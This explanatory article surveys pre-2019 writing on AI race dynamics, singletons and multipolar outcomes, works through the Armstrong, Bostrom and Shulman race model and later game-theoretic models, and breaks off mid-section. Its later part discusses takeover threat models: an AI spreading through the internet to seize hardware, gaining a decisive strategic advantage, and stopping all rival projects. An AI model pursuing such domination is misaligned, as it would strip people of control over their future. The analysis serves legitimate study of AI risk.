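# Race dynamics and multipolar competition in AI risk writing before 2019

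## What writers before 2019 meant by a race, a singleton and a multipolar world

In writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, a race dynamic is a situation in which developers take more risk or move faster because they fear that a rival will overtake them. A multipolar outcome is a world after advanced AI in which several powers, firms or populations of minds compete and none controls the rest. Its opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. From the early 1990s through 2018, a small circle of economists, philosophers and programmers wrote most of this literature, at first on a mailing list and in a small magazine, and later in journals, university reports and one bestselling book.

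### Explosion, takeoff and upload

Much of that writing goes back to a paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

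That word was too strong. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before it, any number of redesigns fits inside two years. But if every redesign takes a year and brings half the improvement of the last, the machine soon stops getting noticeably better. The outcome depends on the returns to each round, which Yudkowsky later examined in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper of some ninety pages that starts from Good's paragraph. Good's own opening sentence says that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, so this literature begins with an argument for speed, made on behalf of the whole species rather than one competitor.

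Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. In a fast takeoff, one laboratory's program might match the lab's own engineers on a Monday and surpass the world's researchers by the end of the month. In a slow takeoff, the same gains take decades, while dozens of firms buy, copy and improve each other's products. Takeoff speed determines how much a lead matters. A six-month lead may be decisive in a three-week takeoff but means little in one that lasts thirty years.

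Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky took opposite sides of that dispute. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, expected gradual change. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, expected a "hard" (very fast) takeoff. Their 2008 exchange became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky's paper on returns has a section on "local versus distributed" explosions, which covers the question of one or many in different terms, as whether the gains pile up in one place or spread across an economy.

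An upload is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Hanson gave the standard example in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where a brain is scanned, a model with the same connections is run on a fast computer, and the copy is trained for a job and then copied a million times. His earlier *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) predicted that cheap copying would bring fast reproduction and falling wages. Such a world is also the clearest example of a multipolar outcome, because vast numbers of minds compete for work and nobody is in charge of them all.

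### One power or many

In the summer of 1998, members of the Extropians' mailing list, an online forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, were arguing about whether the future would hold one power or several. Hanson had written a mathematical paper about descendants of humanity who race each other to colonise space. A reader objected that the paper assumed superintelligence "is not singular". Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that he assumed only that some of our descendants expand and that their strategies vary.

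Seven weeks later, on 8 September, the word "singleton" appears on the same list. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as "a power which does not face any external competition", constrained only by physics and its own standards. He presented this as a definition he had already given and pointed readers to a "bulky but very unfinished" paper, so the term must be a little older than the message. He was correcting Yudkowsky's description of the idea as a noncompetitive ecology, which he said could mislead because a singleton could choose to run a "tooth-and-claw" ecology inside itself.

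By November, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton, as he admitted in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*. He wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He meant something closer to global efficiency, and he used Hanson's space race as a counterexample. A world that uses up its resources competing for territory is globally wasteful, so it has no singleton. He added that the singleton hypothesis leaves open what purpose the efficiency would serve.

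Later writers took up the definition of a singleton in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that develops remarks he had published in 2002. It describes a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. This definition emphasizes the agency's ability to act, whereas the earlier emphasis was on its having no rivals.

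His examples of a possible singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an upload that had enhanced itself and taken over the world. A singleton could also arise without anyone setting out to create it. A moral code might spread because its followers favour one another, until holding out is no longer worthwhile, and if the code were prescriptive enough, the result would count as a singleton. An ordinary world government would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

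A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom suggested that life inside one could resemble life in a liberal democratic state, where people pursue their own disparate goals, and he imagined a machine that enforced a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants would hardly notice it. He also thought a singleton could go wrong. If a state turns bad, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to do these things.

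On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. The concept is so broad that predicting a singleton does not mean predicting oppression, freedom or even the end of competition, which could continue fiercely under the agency at the top. His prediction also softened. In 1998 his thesis was that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future"; by 2005 it was that one would form eventually, which he thought more likely than not.

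The meaning of "multipolar" also shifts a little between texts. In his note, Bostrom uses "multipolar world" for the situation in which somebody tries to create a singleton by force while opposing agencies still hold significant power, so the question of supremacy is not yet settled. In the later literature, a multipolar outcome is the result if nobody gains supremacy.

A race happens in the earlier stage, before anyone has finished. Two laboratories might each believe that the other is a few months from finishing, and each might drop a month of testing that it would have done had it been alone. Neither wants the extra danger, but neither can remove it by holding back, because the other may then finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this situation mathematically in 2013. The race may end with one winner who dominates the world or with several powers who go on competing,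 so a writer can fear races without having a view on which outcome will follow.

Members of the Extropians' list also talked about reaching superintelligence first, in cruder terms. den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, urged his fellow members to watch the key technologies and to acquire wealth "by any effective means" for a superintelligence research facility of their own, which would give them "a real chance of success". He thought their head start and concentration of talent gave them a huge edge. The reply, *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, must be by Yudkowsky, since it mentions his own essays. It said that the Extropians had no money and no power, and that all working together would simply slow things down.

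### Who wrote it, and where

The mailing list belonged to the Extropy Institute. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, Max More first published the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the institute with a colleague named Bell in 1990, and the list followed in 1991. The group that a reporter for The Observer (1995) met in a Culver City apartment included programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who wanted to go beyond the limits of biology. Hanson's essay on uploads appeared in the magazine. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong contributor who pieced together the back issues up to 1996, singled out Yudkowsky on AI and Hanson on economics. By 1997 the institute was moving the magazine to the web and described the list as its most popular service.

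Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, a paper he revised in September 1998 while at the London School of Economics, cited Hanson's essay and thanked Hanson, Anders Sandberg, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Hal Finney and Mark Gubrud, among others. Some of the same people took part in a 1998 discussion of the novelist Vernor Vinge's claim that history becomes unpredictable once minds greater than ours exist. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) asked thirty-four people, including Bostrom, to comment on the claim. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list. Bostrom posted his message defining the singleton during those two weeks. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), collects fifteen of the messages,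 written by eight people and including four by Hanson.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. It later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, tells the story of that period through him and Bostrom. Bostrom moved into academic journals, publishing his note on the singleton in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006, some eight years after the term appeared on the mailing list.

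In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a small multidisciplinary group that in its first years had only three other salaried researchers. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that its researchers felt strongly constrained to produce papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. Hanson was a research associate. In November 2006 the institute helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which later became Hanson's own, and LessWrong grew out of it. Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008. A year later Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning risks of extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI got out of hand and became the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Armstrong, first author on the race model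 paper, had joined the institute as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011.

Other centres grew up around the Oxford institute. Its former administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Sandberg dates to 2012 and the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 2013. The Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts followed in 2014. Two centres with a wider remit, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in 2016. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, came to Oxford to set up the Governance of AI Program, which eventually became the institute's largest team. Sandberg explains that even a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting developers to build and deploy safe systems is an entirely separate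 set of problems.

Bostrom's note on the singleton lists five works. One is his own, three are by Hanson, Drexler and Gubrud, all of whom he had thanked in 1997, and only Robert Wright's *Nonzero* comes from outside this circle. That is one short note, and a count across the whole literature might show a less closed circle. Sandberg also belongs to the group whose history he tells, and he warns that his account is not unbiased. Still, when Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on something, they have not reached the same result independently, and a subject that none of them took up could easily go missing for years.

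A race between AI developers can be seen as the setting for a disaster or as the danger itself. Suppose one of two competing laboratories releases a system that its makers did not understand, and the system does great harm. On the first reading, the danger was the faulty system, and the race explains why nobody caught the fault. On the second, the danger was the race, because any two laboratories in that position would have done the same, and repairing this one system would leave the next pair in the same position. Only the second reading covers cases where every system works as intended and nobody abuses it, but competition still erodes things that people value. Researchers did not name that kind of harm "structural risk" until 2019.

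Early texts give mixed evidence on whether writers saw competition as a danger in itself or mainly as a setting for other dangers. In 1997 Bostrom listed many questions for a future philosophy of superintelligence, including what its motives would be, whether one superintelligence could control another, and whether people could keep up with it. None concerns rival developers rushing to build it, although a few paragraphs later he surveys brain-building projects in America, Europe and Japan and remarks that the field is getting "really hot". The essay does discuss military rivalry, but under nanotechnology. Eight years later, he put dangerous arms races first in a list of problems that a singleton would solve. That note clearly treats competition as a danger, though its subject is the remedy. Texts written up to the end of December 2018 can show how common each view was, while later work bears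 on whether their claims have held up.

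## The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) takes the dilemma of the two laboratories that skip tests for fear of each other and models it as a game that can be solved exactly. The Future of Humanity Institute issued the eight-page report in October 2013, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Economists and political scientists who model AI races still cite it, usually to change one of its assumptions.

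"Racing to the Precipice" argues that a race makes the winner careless about safety. How careless depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other, how many teams there are, how much skill counts compared with recklessness, and what the teams know about their own and each other's abilities. The only result that surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman was that knowing more about these abilities makes the winner more careless. Later modellers have disputed that result more than any other in the paper.

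### The rules of the game

In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thus assume that precautions slow a team down, but whether this is true of real developers is a separate question.

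The AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level. The losing teams' precautions do not affect the probability of disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

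Capability and safety share one scale, so the ceiling µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, the most capable team possible ties with the least capable one if the first takes every precaution and the second takes none, since both score 0. At µ = 2, the careful team wins 1 to 0. As µ approaches zero, capability hardly matters, and the outcome depends almost entirely on who takes the fewest precautions.

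Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

### How much safety teams choose

In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams face the same problem and choose the same safety level s, so each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

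1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. This holds for any number of teams.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win is worth es. The expected gain is ε × es/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. Teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, which gives s = µ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, they choose total safety.

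In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, x, and can match its safety to it. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a more capable team still ends up with a higher score, so the most capable team wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A small cut in safety lifts a team past any rival whose capability is just above its own. How many rivals that covers depends on s′, the rate at which safety rises with capability. If stronger teams spend most of their extra capability on safety, scores are close together and a small cut overtakes many rivals. Setting the gain from a small cut equal to the loss gives es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

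In the public-information case, where every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff is about s − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − e)s if it loses. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once Δ is at least es, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is s = Δ/e.

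Suppose the leader has capability 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses safety 0.3 and scores 0.5, which the runner-up cannot beat even with zero safety. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, it would score 0.4, and the runner-up could win with safety 0.05. The runner-up would take that 5% chance of success because a rival's victory is worth nothing to it. At e = 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.6, because the runner-up then has an expected payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes the leader or stays behind.

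Averaging 1 − s over all possible winners gives the risk of disaster. In the table, k stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to this |

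### Working the numbers

Putting a few values into these formulas gives the following risks.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, two bitter rivals who know neither side's capability each take half of the possible precautions, so the risk is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages two thirds and its safety level is half its capability, so the risk averages two thirds. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average risk is again two thirds.

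Doubling µ makes skill count for more. A given cut in safety raises the chance of winning by half as much, and teams with no information stop cutting safety altogether. With private information, the winner's average safety doubles to two thirds. With public information, the average gap in skill also doubles to two thirds, but the risk falls only to 42%, because safety cannot go above 1 and so part of a very large lead does not reduce the risk.

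Halving enmity instead, as in the third row, has exactly the same effect as doubling µ when teams know nothing or everything, since those two formulas depend only on the ratio of µ to e. It helps much less with private information, where the risk falls only from 67% to 56%. As enmity falls, a team gains less from beating a rival, but the teams' scores also move closer together, so a given cut in safety overtakes more rivals. The two effects nearly cancel. As e approaches zero, with two teams and µ = 1, the private-information risk approaches one third, even though the teams hardly care who wins. This strange result depends on the model's assumption that luck plays no part in the race.

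Going from two teams to five, with full enmity and µ = 2, raises the risk in every column. A team with no information starts with only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and the risk rises from 0% to 60%. With public information, five teams are spread over the same range of capability as two were, so the average gap between the top two shrinks from two thirds to one third.

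Adding teams does not always increase the risk, though. With private information, e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others. With public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22%.

### Does knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman write in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge.

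The first step, from knowing nothing to knowing one's own capability, raises the risk or leaves it unchanged for every value of n, e and µ. The second step, to knowing everyone's capability, sometimes lowers it. In the third row of the table, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge in the body of the report that this can happen when µ and enmity are both low. Their formulas imply a slightly stronger result, that public information is safer whenever e is below 1 and µ is below e, however many teams there are. With two teams and e = 0.5, it stays safer until µ reaches about 1.67. At full enmity, the two are equally risky up to µ = 1, and public information is worse above that.

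"Racing to the Precipice" explains well why, at high µ, risk falls faster with private information than with public information. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, the winner is dangerous if it has a close rival, which is much more common. The risk therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ with private information, but only in proportion to 1/µ with public information.

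The derivation also has a gap. For the first two cases, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show only that a team can't gain from a tiny change in its safety level, but in an equilibrium it can't gain from a large change either. The no-information result does meet this condition. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, a team at safety 0.5 has an expected payoff of 0.25, which would fall to 0.238 at safety 0.4 and 0.243 at safety 0.6. The paper also doesn't address whether other equilibria exist. Ten years later, political scientists and economists supplied the missing proof for a two-player version with luck added.

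### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected that the 2013 game ignores the uncertainty of research, because the highest score always wins. Their model of two states racing to a dangerous military technology keeps nearly everything else from that game, but the state with the lower score sometimes wins. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how often this happens. The first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 game.

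More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting safety does more to improve a team's chance of winning. Knowing nothing remains at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. But whether it is dangerous to know the rival's capability now depends on how much luck affects the outcome. With µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is riskier only when m is above about 6, and safer below that.

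With public information, the danger is greatest when two rival states are almost level. Luck matters most between near equals, so a little randomness makes a small cut in safety much less useful to them, and both quickly become more careful. With private information, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and their incentives change slowly as the role of luck grows.

Their evidence that public information is worse in a race with almost no luck is weaker than it looks. They state that, in the limit, public information is riskier whenever µ exceeds ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e), or 3 at full enmity. This condition is stricter than it needs to be, because at full enmity and µ = 2 the 2013 formulas already give a risk of 42% with public information and 33% with private information. At µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, the same formulas put both risks at about 49.5%, so any difference that appears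 at those values above m = 6 must shrink to almost nothing as luck is removed.

Adding luck to the model also removes the odd result about friendly teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with private information, states choose full safety as enmity goes to zero, as one would expect if they do not mind who wins.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrate the four combinations of small or large gaps and private or public information with historical cases. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik is their example of a close race in public view, South Africa's hidden nuclear programme is their example of a close race that secrecy prevented, and the Non-Proliferation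 Treaty is their example of states that openly trail and so do not try. They picked these cases to fit the four combinations. The missile case also measures the wrong thing, because the model is about skipped precautions, not the size of stockpiles.

In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety affects the outcome, but real programmes run risky tests before anyone has won. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, both sides generally take fewer precautions at high enmity. This is because each side bears all of the delay from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

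In the public-information version of the 2013 game, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer, but this may not hold more generally. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper, that it is true only when enmity is low. Between bitter enemies, a larger gap can increase the danger, because the trailing state uses the risky technology before learning to make it safe.

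There is also a little evidence from human players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a stylised race led players to develop AI unsafely. This agrees with the private-information case, in which weak teams take the risks, though players in an experiment face no real disaster.

### Letting teams see and respond

In the 2013 game, all teams choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, so no team can respond to another's choice. Armstrong and colleagues justify looking at the equilibrium by imagining that teams gradually cut safety in response to one another. But they don't model that process, and it doesn't allow for a team slowing down because it sees a rival do so.

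*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. While the more advanced firm keeps going, there is a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race ends by a definite date in every equilibrium, because a firm that reaches this date knows that if it stops, its rival will want to stop too.

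In one of their illustrative examples, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of development time, while competing firms would stop between about 1.9 and 3.5 units. Competition makes the race longer and more dangerous, but does not extend it indefinitely.

If news that one firm has stopped reaches the other slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain. The danger here comes from too little information, whereas in the 2013 abstract more information increases the danger.

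The reversal has an exception when each firm also suspects that its rival might be a fanatic who never stops. At middling levels of trust, faster news means that a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Improving transparency can then destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restores it only once the news is very fast.

The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at top speed with pacing, which means moving no faster than safety research once the firms are level. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on how the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous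 racing is, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the hazard cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Permanent pacing is not an equilibrium below 0.5, and flat-out racing is not one above 1. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, so the firms can be stuck racing even though both would prefer to pace. When the hazard is 0.9, for example, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down gets 0.3448 if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down, a small difference but enough to keep the race going.

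They then suppose that a firm sees only the models its rival has deployed, so internal models stay hidden for a while. For a middle range of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm build up a large lead before its rival finds out.

These two 2026 models and the 2013 report mostly concern different kinds of knowledge. In the 2013 model, teams learn how able their rivals are before making a single choice that nobody can respond to. In the 2026 models, firms learn what their rivals are doing in time to respond. The first kind of knowledge can be harmful while the second is useful. But a rule requiring developers to keep their progress secret blocks both, so the 2013 result is a weak basis for such a rule. The 2026 models are also simple, with two firms and a hazard that both know, and in the middle range transparency makes restraint possible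 but doesn't guarantee it.

Other recent models disagree on whether greater danger would calm a race. The 2013 game cannot address this question because it fixes the value of a disaster at zero for everybody. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more danger favours pacing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. All its players suffer the same loss in a catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second, and a worse catastrophe makes reckless deployment rational in more situations. The conclusions seem to differ because a leading firm that slows down in the first model reduces the danger it faces itself, at least for a time, while in the second, holding back saves nobody if the other side deploys anyway.

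*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) looks for conditions in which two countries would each choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Its winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1, resembles enmity. It replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe, arguing that governments face a yes-or-no decision of this kind.

### What else the game leaves out

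Armstrong and colleagues list several possible refinements in a footnote, such as teams having only a rough idea of each other's capabilities or different levels of enmity towards different rivals. They leave these out because they consider the simple model enough to be useful.

If teams differed in enmity, the leader's safety precautions in the public-information game would depend on the runner-up's enmity and hardly at all on its own, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. A leader with no ill will towards anyone would still have to cut corners if a team that hated it were close behind.

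The game also ends when the first AI is built, so the model excludes cases where a second project finishes a month later or several AIs compete. This follows from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's assumption that the first AI will be extremely powerful, which other writers of the period defended at length.

The model draws each team's capability at random, regardless of the team's size. If two teams merge, they get one draw like any other team, rather than becoming a stronger team that could take more safety precautions with less risk of losing the race. The model therefore probably understates the benefit of mergers.

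### What the authors recommended

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought little could be done about µ, because the technology largely determines it. The best option they saw was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This would have a large effect in their model, where a higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases, but they do not say which approaches they have in mind.

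Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were more hopeful about reducing enmity. They suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies and discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. They thought that with enough coordination, teams might also agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium. They summed up the idea as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs."

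Sharing technology, one item on that list, can backfire under the model's own formulas. It makes teams more alike, which narrows the gap between the top two. With public information, the leader's safety is Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity, so if sharing halves both, the leader takes the same precautions as before. Sharing increases safety only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap.

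Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also favoured having fewer teams and encouraging groups to merge, though they accepted that dividing teams could help in a few special situations. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives this some support with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so consolidation can make people better off, though only in some environments. The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off.

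Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were more cautious about information in their 2013 report than in its abstract. They doubted that anyone could do much to control what teams know. They would encourage teams to share more where µ and enmity are both low, and to keep their knowledge to themselves where either is high. They added in a footnote that such secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which their advice on enmity depends on.

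## The view that one project will win

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the first AI would settle what came next, years before Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built their race model on that idea. The paper was a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. When Yudkowsky (2006) drafted it, he could find no major works on the subject to cite. Later writers filled some of the gap. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, colleagues of Yudkowsky's, surveyed the arguments in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), and Bostrom devoted chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014) to whether the front-runner would end up ruling the world.

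The case rests on four claims:

1. Once an AI can improve itself, its abilities grow very fast.
2. The gains stay with the project that made them, so the leader pulls away.
3. A leader that has pulled away can stop every follower.
4. It chooses to do so.

If all four claims are true, the first project to build such a machine takes control of the world, or its machine does. The race determines which project that is and how careful it is, and nobody gets a second try. But the conclusion requires all four claims, so someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only a 24% chance.

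### A fast takeoff

Yudkowsky argues mostly for the claim about speed. He thinks the distance from a village idiot to Einstein, which people see as enormous, is small on the scale of all possible minds, so a machine might cross it quickly. He also notes that our ancestors became vastly more effective in the world while natural selection acted on their genes at a roughly steady rate. An AI might also take over much more hardware, for example by spreading through the internet.

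His last reason is that self-improvement may have a critical point, as a nuclear reactor does. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements. A chain started by one improvement then dies out after about 1,667 improvements. If each leads to 1.0006 instead, the chain can go on indefinitely, and the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,156 rounds. The figure of 1.0006 comes from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942.

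The reactor comparison supports the idea of a threshold but not any particular speed. The doubling takes nineteen minutes if each round of improvement takes a second, and more than three years if each round takes a day. The calculation also assumes that the thousandth improvement is as productive as the first, which Good's critics doubt.

Yudkowsky's core argument required less speed than his critics often supposed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a December 2008 blog post listing his positions, he said that the argument would survive a takeoff lasting two years. He still expected that an intelligence explosion, if one happened at all, would look fast to a human. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window.

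Muehlhauser and Salamon support the claim about speed with a different argument, listing what a machine mind could do that a brain can't. It could run on more hardware, think faster, copy itself, edit its own code and share one set of goals with its copies. These advantages are good reasons to expect machines to overtake people, but weaker reasons to expect one machine to overtake the others, since rival machines would have them too.

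### Gains that stay with the leader

Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages that would let a project achieve complete world domination. In *Superintelligence* he argues that a lead of only months in reaching strong superintelligence might give a project enough time to stop its rivals.

If every project's abilities doubled each month during takeoff, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival would be 64 times as capable. If abilities doubled every two years instead, the same lead would make it about 19% more capable.

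The calculation works only if the follower has to repeat every step itself. If it can copy the leader's latest program, the leader's advantage lasts only as long as the copying takes. Part of Bostrom's reply to this difficulty is that an AI project could keep secrets better than a human organisation. Human organisations leak because their members have their own interests, so rivals can hire them away or bribe them. A project whose research was done mostly by copies of one AI, all with the same goals, would have far fewer people whom rivals could recruit or bribe.

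Yudkowsky's reason was that an AI could need little from outside the project that built it. In his 2008 list he claimed that a well-designed mind would learn so efficiently that a small group of programmers could teach it, with a large pool of online data becoming useful later. Such a project would not depend on customers, suppliers or other researchers, so its progress need not spread to them. Today's leading language models fit this picture badly, because they learn from much of the public web before anyone teaches them anything specific. Yudkowsky could answer that they are not the efficient minds he meant, but then there is not yet an example of one.

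He also pointed to our own species. Chimpanzees are very close evolutionary relatives of ours, and humans got all the technology because they reached the key thresholds slightly earlier. This is striking evidence for a first-mover effect, but chimpanzees could not read what humans had written, while two AI laboratories that hire from the same universities and read the same papers can learn from each other. Whether gains concentrate in one place was a main subject of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and later evidence can help show how large leads are.

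The claim that leaders pull away does not strictly require a fast takeoff, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published by AI Impacts in September 2019. He took seriously the usual objection that, in a slow takeoff, a single project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He also conceded that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few leading nations, which kept each other in check, and never in just one.

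### The power to stop everyone else

A large lead in intelligence is useless against rivals until it produces something that works in the physical world. Yudkowsky gives three examples of how that might happen, each with a different threshold.

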